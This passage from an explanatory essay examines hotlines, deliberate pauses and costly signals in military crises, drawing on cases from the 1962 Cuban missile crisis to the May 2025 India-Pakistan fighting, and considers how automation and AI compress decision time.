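The superpowers used the line again in October 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. In his *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), sent by hotline on 23 October, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained that Israel had broken a new ceasefire. The first copy arrived at 12:36 p.m., and President Richard Nixon replied 34 minutes later, at 1:10 p.m. He promised to press Israel and asked Brezhnev to press Egypt, but the fighting continued.

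The most dangerous letter came the following night, apparently through the Soviet embassy rather than the hotline. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), received at 10 p.m. on 24 October, Brezhnev proposed joint action to enforce the ceasefire and threatened to consider acting alone if the Americans refused. Washington put its forces on alert around midnight. It delivered its written answer to the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m., according to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*. Soviet intelligence had more than five hours to notice the alert before Moscow could read Nixon's answer. Governments that have a hotline may still send their most urgent messages another way, or act before they write.

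President Jimmy Carter used the hotline on 28 December 1979 to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, as UPI (1979) reported, and Brezhnev's reply arrived early the next day. But Carter's message also came too late, because the Soviet airlift had begun around Christmas and troops had already helped to overthrow the Afghan government. The Politburo approved a reply that rejected Carter's view, as the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Minutes No 177 of the CC CPSU Politburo meeting* (1979) records, and the troops stayed for nine years. Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, found that neither leader wrote with any intention of cooperating over Afghanistan. A faster message could hardly have reversed the invasion, and Carter would have needed to send a convincing one before it began.

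### Why China may not answer

American officials have often had trouble getting any answer from Beijing. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). The two countries' presidents already had a secure telephone link, agreed in 1998. Their defense ministries got one in 2008.

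The newer line failed in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who refused to talk. The Chinese defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. American officials had believed the two sides built the line for this kind of incident.

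Carla Freeman, who studies Chinese foreign policy at Johns Hopkins University, and her co-author Alison McFarland attribute much of the silence to how the Chinese system makes decisions. Chinese officers below the top leadership have little authority to deal with foreigners and risk accusations of foreign influence if they do. They wait until the leadership has consulted the party and the government and settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer." On this account, better hotline equipment would save almost no time. A rival in a hurry could also mistake the silence of an officer who has no instructions for preparation to fight.

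Chinese leaders also have reasons to distrust hotlines themselves. They blame many incidents on American patrols near China's coast, and a reliable way to manage incidents would make it safer for the patrols to continue. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving seatbelts to drivers who speed. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call could waste. Hu Bo, of Peking University, argues that China cannot be as open as the United States because China is militarily weaker, whereas the Soviet Union was roughly an equal. Beijing would rather discuss what it sees as the underlying cause, which is that the United States refuses to respect China's political system and core interests.

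These explanations imply that Beijing can answer when it wants to, as it did in 2020. Chinese commanders feared that President Donald Trump might attack before the American election, and retired officers and scholars who met unofficially passed this fear on to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, then reassured his counterpart over the defense line. Ruhl writes that Milley reportedly promised to call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed this call because it thought war might be close, and saw no such danger in the balloon incident. This is somewhat encouraging, because it means China might answer in a very serious crisis. But officials need time to work out how serious an incident is, and they may have little time in an automated clash.

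Some Chinese policy writing does favor faster contact. A commentary in China-US Focus calls for both countries to use their hotlines more often and with less notice. According to The Watch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025 that he and China's defense minister had agreed to set up new military channels. Freeman and McFarland expect little from such announcements. They see more promise in Ruhl's idea of a text line that would let an officer confirm receipt without formally replying. An American commander would then at least know the message had arrived, and the Chinese officer would not have to improvise a policy.

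### The India-Pakistan line in May 2025

India and Pakistan have a more modest link, a telephone line that has connected their armies' directors general of military operations since 1971. In normal times, their offices speak every week. In May 2025, the line first failed and then helped to end the fighting.

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The Indian director, Lt. Gen. Rajiv Ghai, said he tried to contact his Pakistani counterpart after the strikes to explain them. Pakistan rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. The two countries then fought with drones, missiles and aircraft for three days. On 10 May the Pakistani director called Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time, and they agreed that all firing would stop at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire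 held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

The call was only part of what stopped the fighting. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop, and Asia Times credits restraint, private contacts and outside mediation with keeping the fighting limited. The officers on the line turned a political decision into a set time for thousands of soldiers to stop shooting, and they had 85 minutes to get the order out. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the two countries have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name." That is too harsh for a line that carried the ceasefire, but Pakistan's earlier refusal shows why they are worried.

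### Forged messages

During the same crisis, after Indian strikes on 10 May, convincing forgeries circulated on social media, including AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert and faked satellite images of wrecked airfields. Nazir and Imtiaz write that these spread faster than intelligence services could check them, but do not report that either government acted on the forgeries. Even so, staff who have to examine a fake recording have less time for real warnings, and a frightened public may demand a response before the staff finish checking.

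In November 2008, after gunmen attacked Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister phoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert before it learned that the call was a hoax. The caller did not need AI, but a cloned voice would make such a hoax easier to carry out and harder to detect.

A dedicated line offers some protection against impersonation, because the two governments install the terminals, exchange encryption keys in advance and test the connection constantly. If India hears a recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert, an Indian officer can ask about it over the line and know that the answer comes from the Pakistani army. The answer may still be a lie, so Indian analysts would have to compare it with other evidence, such as whether Pakistani missile units had left their bases.

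A forged message from a compromised hotline terminal would be worse than an ordinary forgery, because users have good reason to trust the terminal. In 1967 the Soviets repeatedly asked whether President Johnson was physically at the American end before they would begin the exchange. It still makes sense to ask, and governments could also use their embassies to confirm any message that would lead them to attack.

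### A worked example

Suppose one of A's armed drones malfunctions over the strait and sinks one of B's patrol boats. A wants to tell B by hotline that nobody ordered the attack. In the table below, the figures for transmission, translation, delivery and consultation come from the first exchange on 10 June 1967, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A learns of the attack and decides to write | 20 | Assumed |
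| The message travels to B | 4 | 1967 |
| B translates it and takes it to its leader | 13 | 1967 |
| B checks the claim against its own sensors | 30 | Assumed |
| B's leader consults advisers and decides | 25 | 1967 |
| New orders reach B's forces | 20 | Assumed |
| Total | 112 | |

Message time, measured from A's decision to B's, is 72 minutes. A first needs 20 minutes to decide, and B needs another 20 afterward to pass on orders, so the total is 112 minutes.

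If B plans to respond by shipping troops to the disputed island and needs three days to load them, the message arrives with about 70 hours to spare. A 12-hour wait like the one in 2001 would still leave 58 hours. If B plans a missile strike on A's port one hour after the sinking, the new orders come 52 minutes too late. If B's shore batteries automatically fire at A's other drones within ten seconds, no message between governments can prevent the first shots.

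AI could shorten several of these steps. Instant transmission and translation would save 12 minutes, though leaders might also want a careful translation. On 8 June 1967, a rough translation of one of Kosygin's messages was ready at 10:28 a.m., but the official one was not ready until 12:35 p.m., according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. If software also cut B's checking from 30 minutes to five, the total would fall to 75 minutes, still too slow to stop the strike.

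Giving junior officials more authority would help at least as much. Suppose A lets a duty officer report malfunctions after five minutes, and B lets its own duty officer take five minutes to decide to postpone a strike instead of waiting 25 minutes for the leader. The total drops to 40 minutes, and B doesn't launch its missiles. But both governments would have to trust their officers with these decisions, and B's officer would have to believe A's report. By Freeman and McFarland's account, the Chinese system is far from allowing officers this authority.

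### After the first exchange

A hotline may be useless when automated systems respond to each other within seconds. If a message takes 72 minutes and two systems respond to each other every five seconds, they can exchange 864 responses in that time. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He still wants a military hotline for AI incidents so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or under investigation.

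His two positions are compatible, because most fast exchanges end or slow down before the war does. Drones crash, batteries run out of missiles, and operators switch systems off. In the example, the first clash between A's drones and B's batteries might last two minutes. B's leaders would then have to decide whether to bomb A's port, and A's leaders whether to retaliate. Those decisions could take hours, and an explanation that arrives in 72 minutes could affect both. On 8 June 1967 Johnson likewise wrote to the Soviets after the attack on the Liberty was over, in time to keep them from misreading the American planes that followed. In May 2025 the military line did not prevent the first strikes, but it helped stop the fighting on the fourth day.

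This works only if B has not also delegated its retaliation to machines and if A's explanation is believable. A could support its explanation by showing B that it has grounded its other drones, or by sharing flight data that B can compare with its own radar tracks.

The link also has to survive the first attacks. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that the Moscow-Washington line might fail in all but the most limited nuclear attack, and the Australian scholar Desmond Ball, who reached a similar conclusion in 1991. In a conventional war, cyberattacks or strikes on satellites and cables could cut the line even if both sides wanted to keep it. Ruhl argues that a text-only channel would be easier to protect because it needs much less equipment and bandwidth than voice or video. Governments could also agree not to target each other's terminals and relay stations, and would then have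 to make sure that their targeting software excluded those sites.

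## Deliberate pauses: buying time when waiting is costly

A government that cannot speed up its messages can still delay its next strike. A deliberate pause gives the government's leaders time to check their facts and argue about what to do. It can also show the rival that a way out is still open.

These two purposes often conflict. Leaders think more freely when nobody outside the room knows what they are considering, but a rival cannot respond to a pause it has not noticed. If leaders announce what they know and then wait, the rival may back down, or it may use the time to hide its missiles or get them ready to fire.

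### Six secret days in 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. By the end of his first meeting about the sites, he expected to bomb them. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an air strike on the missiles, according to the transcript in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* (1996). He left open only whether to attack airfields or invade as well. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because after that any missile that survived could hit the East Coast. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to attack without warning.

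Kennedy and his advisers had some time. That evening the CIA estimated that the whole complex could be ready within two weeks, though a single missile might be ready much sooner. Taylor said there was "no hurry in our book" and asked for two or three more days of photographs, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. He also warned that if the Americans revealed their intentions, Soviet crews could move the mobile missiles under trees almost at once. So Kennedy kept to his public schedule while his advisers argued in secret.

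New photographs made a strike look more urgent but less likely to work. By 20 October analysts believed that 16 missiles were already operational and that about 50 would be by mid-December. Kennedy agreed that the threat grew worse each day, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). A day later, analysts had located about 30 missiles but assumed that Cuba held about 48. Taylor told Kennedy that a strike could at best destroy 90 percent of the known missiles, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), which would have left about 21 of the assumed 48. McNamara and the military leaders also agreed that a strike would inevitably lead to an invasion.

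Extra time did not push everyone toward restraint. On 19 October the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that after a sleepless night he favored a strike. Taylor, who had seen no hurry three days earlier, now thought it was "now or never". Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor. Late that afternoon McNamara and others came to think that the United States could blockade Cuba first and still bomb later if the blockade failed. Robert Kennedy took particular note of this, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Being able to bomb later made waiting less risky than Taylor feared.

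Kennedy chose the blockade, which he called a quarantine. At the same meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had asked for an action followed by a pause, so that the great powers could step back from the brink. Llewellyn Thompson, the government's leading expert on the Soviet Union, wanted at least 24 hours between announcing the blockade and enforcing it, so that Moscow could send new instructions to its ship captains. Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October, and the navy began enforcing it on the morning of the 24th, about 39 hours later. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. This delay gave Khrushchev a chance to back down, which he had not had during the six secret days because he did not know that the Americans had found the missiles.

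Two months later, President Kennedy said that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). Robert Kennedy had no doubt that a decision within 48 hours would have meant an air strike and then an invasion, according to the Belfer Center's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*. Both men had reason to praise a process that had ended well, but the recording of 16 October supports their accounts.

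The Cuban missile crisis is still only one case, and time was not the only thing that mattered. The United States Institute of Peace argues that the outcome might have been very different under another president. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* criticizes Kennedy's claim that a public confrontation was necessary, and calls the week that followed "near-deadly". Kennedy could have used more of the time before he went public to approach Khrushchev quietly, though he would have risked losing surprise.

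### The U-2 shot down on 27 October

On the most dangerous day of the crisis, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy had agreed several days earlier to answer such an attack immediately, as History News Network's *October 27, 1962* recounts. Taylor now urged him to bomb the responsible anti-aircraft site the next day. Kennedy put off the decision until he knew whether the Soviets would keep firing and how they would answer his latest offer, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

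Kennedy was not willing to wait long. At 9 p.m. he approved calling up 14,000 air reservists for a possible invasion. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he also said that he would bomb the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day and he had their answer by then.

Kennedy was also less alone than popular accounts suggest. When Taylor asked the other chiefs about hitting a single anti-aircraft site, the Air Force's General Curtis LeMay, usually the most eager to attack, said the United States had "little to gain and a lot to lose", according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*. The chiefs still wanted to attack the whole missile force by 29 October, so LeMay was not counseling patience.

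Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, as History News Network explains, although a White House official argued that a site with a Russian crew would not fire by accident. Khrushchev was furious and forbade any more shots without his direct order. An immediate reprisal would have punished him for something he had not ordered, and might have forced him to respond. Instead he had a night to consider Kennedy's terms, and he accepted them the next morning.

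An automated system might well have carried out the earlier decision to retaliate. A program with the rule "if a missile downs a U-2, bomb the site" would have applied it regardless of who gave the order to fire. To make it possible to hold off, as Kennedy did, its designers would have needed to build in a delay and give someone the authority to change the rule.

### Thirty-seven days without bombs

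Two American bombing pauses over North Vietnam show that a rival can have plenty of time and still not negotiate. President Johnson began sustained bombing in March 1965 to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. He paused it for five days in May. The American embassy in Moscow sent a note about the pause to the North Vietnamese embassy there, which returned it. Johnson resumed the bombing on 18 May. The same day, a North Vietnamese representative in Paris presented French officials with a position that some of them thought was softer, but it came too late to extend the pause.

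Johnson paused the bombing again on 24 December 1965, this time for 37 days. American envoys visited dozens of capitals to say that the United States wanted talks. On 29 December the American ambassador in Burma gave a written message to a North Vietnamese diplomat. The diplomat delivered his government's formal reply, which offered nothing new, on 31 January, the day the bombing resumed. Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's leader, had already publicly dismissed the peace campaign as a deception.

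Hanoi could easily see that the bombing had stopped, but the two governments had incompatible aims. Hanoi demanded a permanent and unconditional end to the bombing and a settlement in the South on its own terms, while Washington wanted the South to stay independent and non-communist. Because Johnson could resume the bombing whenever he liked, the pause looked to Hanoi more like an ultimatum than an offer.

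Hanoi also had grounds for suspicion. In a memorandum of 30 November 1965, McNamara had recommended a pause partly to give North Vietnam a face-saving chance to stop, and partly to prepare public opinion for a bigger war if it did not. The number of American troops in South Vietnam rose from about 184,000 at the end of 1965 to about 385,000 a year later. American commanders complained that North Vietnam was using the pause to repair roads and move supplies south.

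In October 1962, Kennedy could offer terms that Khrushchev would accept: a promise not to invade Cuba and a private promise to remove missiles from Turkey. No comparable bargain was available in January 1966, and more time would probably not have produced one.

### Petrov's few minutes

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, had far less time to check whether a war had begun. He was in charge of the control center, south of Moscow, for the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more soon afterward. Chatham House, a London research institute, puts the time available for checks at eight to 15 minutes.

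Petrov had conflicting evidence. Readings from other satellites matched the warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. That rating made him suspicious, because he did not think such a high rating was justified under the conditions that night. Poor weather ruled out a visual check. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov had also spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew its faults. Above all, he thought five missiles were too few, later explaining that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles."

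Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a false alarm. He could relax only when no missiles had landed by the expected time, about 23 minutes later by the National Security Archive's account. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight. High clouds had reflected it into a satellite's sensors when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up, as Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

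Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world* (2022) that Petrov made a good call under stress, but that the story depends on the false assumption that Soviet forces were organized to launch as soon as satellites reported an attack. The Soviet Union had built them to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The satellite warnings may also have gone automatically to the General Staff, in which case Petrov was not the only person between the alarm and the missiles. Forden is more worried, and suggests that the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches.

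Podvig's argument about the five reported missiles is convincing, and it also helps explain why Petrov could risk doubting them. Soviet forces could still retaliate if he dismissed a real attack, but his superiors might start a war if he confirmed a false alarm. The second mistake was much worse, so he had reason to doubt the warning if a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time might have chosen to attack in both 1962 and 1983. This is speculative, and the article grants that very good AI might have recommended restraint. A fairly simple program would have responded correctly to the false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 if its designers had told it to wait for radar to confirm the satellite reports, but not if they had let it act on the satellites alone to save a few minutes.

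### When waiting is worth the risk

A simple inequality captures these choices. A government should pause if the gain it expects from better information and from a possible settlement is larger than the loss it expects from letting the rival move first. In symbols, it should pause if

(*p* + *q*) × *H* > *r* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that checking will show the attack to be a mistake, *q* is the chance that the rival will back down, and *H* is the harm of the war that either outcome would avoid. The chance that the rival strikes during the pause is *r*, and *D* is the extra damage from being hit first.

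Suppose A's radar suggests that B is preparing to attack A's missile bases, and A is deciding whether to strike first or wait an hour. A war would do A 100 units of harm. There is a 10 percent chance that an hour of checking will reveal a false alarm, and a 5 percent chance that B will accept an offer and stand down. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 15 units. If B's forces are slow, the chance that they strike within the hour might be 10 percent, and striking first might spare A 60 units of harm. The expected loss from waiting is then 6 units, so A should wait.

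The table changes the assumptions one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Expected gain from waiting | Expected loss from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is slow, A waits an hour | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10% × 60 = 6 | Wait |
| B has fast strike systems, A waits an hour | 10 + 5 = 15 | 30% × 80 = 24 | Strike |
| B is fast, but A's missiles are on submarines | 10 + 5 = 15 | 30% × 20 = 6 | Wait |
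| B is fast, but A can finish checking in 15 minutes | 10 + 0 = 10 | 8.5% × 80 = 7 | Wait |

In the second row, AI has helped B prepare a strike sooner and find more of A's launchers, so a first strike by B is both more likely and more damaging. A is now better off attacking, even though its evidence is no stronger than before. If A has submarines, it is better off waiting, because it loses little by letting B strike first.

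Faster analysis also helps, because it leaves B only a quarter of the time to strike. But B's leaders cannot receive an offer, debate it and reply in 15 minutes, so the chance of a settlement falls to zero. Software can shorten the time A needs to think without shortening the time B needs. If A's leaders stop waiting as soon as they finish their own check, they will be better informed, but B will have had no chance to back down.

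The 15 minutes may also be optimistic. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. When the organizers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. These checks would use up some of the time saved, though leaders who had trained with the system beforehand would presumably need fewer explanations.

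Better detection can make waiting harder. In 1962 a strike looked unattractive partly because analysts had found only about 30 of some 48 missiles. If software had found all 48, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of the known missiles, as Taylor estimated, would have left about five instead of 21, and the case for bombing would have been much stronger. A rival who knows that the other side can find its missiles this well has more reason to fire them early.

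The inequality treats *r* as fixed, but *r* depends on what B expects A to do. With fast strike systems and no submarines, A should stop waiting once the chance of an attack within the hour exceeds about 19 percent. If B's planners work this out and conclude that A is close to striking, they have a reason to strike sooner. That further raises the chance of an attack and may push it past A's threshold. Schelling described this fear of a first strike, which can lead to an attack even if neither side wants a war.

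Real leaders also have to guess at every term. The Joint Chiefs recommended attacking Cuba on 27 October while the CIA believed the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived. Thirty years later the Americans learned that 162 warheads had been on the island, according to a participant's recollection in Time. Kennedy avoided much more harm by waiting than his advisers had assumed.

### Five seconds in Chicago

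For automated systems that react to each other within seconds, the best evidence about pauses comes from the stock market crash that gave the flash war its name. On 6 May 2010, an investment fund's program was selling a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed traders bought the contracts for about nine minutes and then began selling them. Their sales increased the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Soon the high-speed traders were mostly trading the contracts among themselves, because few other investors wanted to buy.

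At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The halt ended the downward spiral even though the fund's program, which had caused it, kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose.

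CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, warned that five seconds might be too short if a major news event moved the market. A few seconds can be enough when prices fall because programs are reacting to each other, but people need longer to work out what real news means.

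The halt also covered only one product. At about the same time, a second collapse began in individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later canceled thousands of trades made at the most extreme prices.

### No umpire between rivals

The Chicago exchange could stop all E-Mini trading at once because every order passed through its computers. Traders didn't have to trust each other to stop, because none could gain by cheating during the five-second pause. Armed rivals have no central authority that can do this. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't switch off a country's missiles, so one side can keep its weapons running while the other pauses.

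Markets also recover from a crash more easily than rivals recover from a military clash. Low prices attract buyers, so some people profit from ending a crash, whereas a weakened mililtary opponent may attract another attack. A missile strike is also irreversible, while an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade afterward.

The military problem is easier in one respect, though, because an exchange of fire between two automated systems needs both of them, while a market with thousands of traders is little affected when one stops selling. In the earlier clash that began with A's stray drone, A could change only the rule for its ships, so that they wait ten minutes and then need an officer's approval before firing at B's battery. B's battery would still shoot down the drone, but it would then have no target left. A would lose a drone but end the exchange without needing B's agreement.

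A pause works only if B's system was reacting to A's. If B planned the attack and intends to continue, A's ten-minute pause gives B time to reload. A therefore has to judge whether it faces a malfunction or an invasion, and it may not be able to tell in the first minute.

### Delays built into weapons and procedures

Some military systems already include waits of this kind. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly waits a set period for word from senior commanders before it passes on launch authority. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, explain that the system was meant to take pressure off Soviet leaders, who could take longer over an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths. But such a system could also make it easier for an accident to end in nuclear war. Depp and Scharre would rather see the United States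 strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, which also makes it less dangerous to wait (see the third row of the table).

The United States requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radar, to confirm a missile attack. Such checks ended two American false alarms. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into the warning computers, and screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. According to Forden, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no missiles and canceled the alert within minutes. Meanwhile, at least ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. All of these steps were reversible. Seven months later a faulty computer chip generated random counts of attacking missiles, and officers again checked the raw data. Depp and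 Scharre ask whether any AI used in nuclear operations should have a similar safeguard, with two systems that use different algorithms and training data. The two systems could still make the same mistake if neither had been trained on data from a real attack.

The United States adopted its confirmation rule without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, and Soviet designers gave Perimeter its waiting period without an American promise. So governments do accept delays unilaterally when they expect to be able to retaliate anyway. A country with a few missiles at known sites may fear that a waiting period would invite an attack.

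Militaries could add delays only to attacks on a rival's territory and let automatic defenses fire immediately. A warship under missile attack would be sunk if it waited an hour to defend itself, but a strike on a rival's port can usually wait. This would not work in every case, because the same ship or battery may be used for both defense and attack.

A government that adopts a delay must also decide whether to tell its rival. If A keeps its ten-minute rule secret, B cannot exploit it but has no reason to feel safer. If A announces the rule, B may be less afraid of a sudden attack, but it learns that it could strike and withdraw within nine minutes. A might instead announce that an officer always reviews such attacks but keep the exact length of the delay secret.

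Physical delays are harder to abandon quickly than written ones. On 20 October 1962, American analysts believed that Soviet crews in Cuba would need about 18 hours to fire a missile after receiving the order. The next day, the CIA thought the operational missiles could be kept ready to fire within two and a half to four hours. Some arms control specialists have proposed restoring such delays by storing warheads away from missiles. Critics reply that in a crisis each side might race to put them back. A software timer is weaker still, because technicians could delete it in minutes without the rival seeing.

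## Costly signals: what automation does to threats and commitments

Hotlines and pauses give a rival time to consider a message, but they don't give it a reason to believe the message. To make a threat believable, a government usually has to do something it would avoid if it were bluffing. Automation can affect whether rivals believe a threat because a machine can carry it out even when the government might later prefer to drop it.

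### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government *sinks costs* when it spends money on a signal in advance, for example by sending troops to defend an ally. The money is gone whether or not a war follows. A government *ties its hands* when it exposes itself to penalties for breaking its word. A president who promises on television to defend the ally spends nothing at the time, but voters, generals or other governments may punish her if she abandons it. Political scientists call these penalties *audience costs*.

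The distinction comes from Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which analyzed both methods with a game model. In the model, leaders never bluff with either one, meaning they never take on the costs and then give way when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon conceded that the logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case, and he could not fully explain why.

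### When a bluffer stays quiet

Suppose A demands that B remove its soldiers from the disputed island. A may be resolved, meaning it will fight if B refuses, or bluffing, and B cannot tell which. Slantchev (2014) works through a case like this in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*. A gets 0 if it leaves things as they are, 10 if B gives in, and −10 if A makes the demand and then backs down.

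To show that it is serious, A can mobilize its army first. Mobilizing costs a resolved A 5 units and a bluffing A 11, perhaps because a government with no plan to fight has a less prepared army. If B gives in, a resolved A ends up with 10 − 5 = 5, which is better than doing nothing. A bluffing A ends up with 10 − 11 = −1, so it would rather stay quiet even if it were certain to succeed. B can therefore conclude that an A that mobilizes will fight. The condition for a signal to separate the two is

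cost to a resolved state < value of winning < cost to a bluffer

The table varies the costs. The last row is an added example.

| Cost to resolved A | Cost to bluffing A | Bluffer's result if B gives in | What B learns from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | −1 | A will fight |
| 5 | 7 | +3 | A will probably fight |
| 1 | 1 | +9 | Very little |

Even the imperfect signal in the second row helps. A bluffer who mobilizes now gains 3 if B gives in but loses 17 if B resists, so bluffing is worthwhile only if B resists less than 15 percent of the time. If mobilizing were free, bluffing would be worthwhile whenever B resisted less than half the time. B can therefore limit bluffing while resisting much less often, so the chance of war in Slantchev's model falls by 70 percent.

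Tying hands works differently because it can turn a bluffer into a state that will fight. Suppose A's leader makes a public promise and would lose 6 units by breaking it. Backing down would then give A −16, while war against a weak opponent would give even a bluffing A −12. A will therefore fight, and a weak B, which would also get −12 from a war, prefers to give in and accept −10.

But B may be tougher than A thinks. If there is a one-in-three chance that B would rather fight than give in, and a war against such an opponent leaves A with −15, a bluffing A can still expect to gain about 1.7 from the promise (⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 15). But one time in three, A ends up in a war it wanted to avoid and is by then too committed to stop.

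Military moves often combine a sunk cost with a change in each side's incentives. Mobilizing costs A money whether or not war follows, and it also improves A's chances of winning a war, so A has less reason to back down and B has more.

### What fits into a few minutes

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The first American ground troops reached Saudi Arabia about a week later, and the heavy armored units, which had to travel by sea, took weeks more. A public promise is a faster signal than a deployment, but it commits a leader only once the public knows about it and cares whether she keeps it. The rival's analysts must also work out whether she would suffer for breaking it.

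*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's. *Installment costs* fall in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. *Reducible costs* fall now, but the state can recover them if it does what it said it would. The examples and the last column of this table apply Quek's scheme to the dispute between A and B.

| Type of cost | Example | Use if B must decide within minutes |
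|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Shipping a division to the coast facing the island | Only if the division is already there |
| Installment | Maintaining a garrison nearby for ten years | Good, if B already knows about it |
| Reducible | Buying landing craft that would pay off only in an invasion | Only if A has already bought them |
| Tied hands | A televised promise to fight | Poor, unless the promise is old and well known |

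In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made people more likely to believe a signal even when the costs were low. The other three types of cost did so only when they were high.

The costly signals that still work under a very short deadline are mostly those that a government sent before the crisis began. If A has kept a garrison near the island for ten years, B knows that A would fight for the island, but B still doesn't know whether A meant to sink a patrol boat this morning, which is what it needs to know after an accidental clash.

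Software can help a rival notice a costly signal sooner, for example by spotting a mobilization in satellite pictures within minutes, but it cannot get a division across the sea much faster. A government in a hurry is therefore likely to do something dangerous, such as raising its nuclear alert level or sending up bombers, rather than something expensive. For example, the United States raised its nuclear alert level in October 1973, and its forces were on alert hours before Moscow could read President Nixon's letter.

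Dangerous signals are quick to send but convey little nuance. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects time pressure to filter out subtler signals, especially the message that a state is ready to fight but will hold fire for now. He acknowledges that his argument is mostly deductive because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

### Do audiences punish leaders who back down?

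Scholars disagree about how much audience costs matter. In 2011 Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that leaders prefer vague threats that leave them a way out, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. In 2012 the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them.

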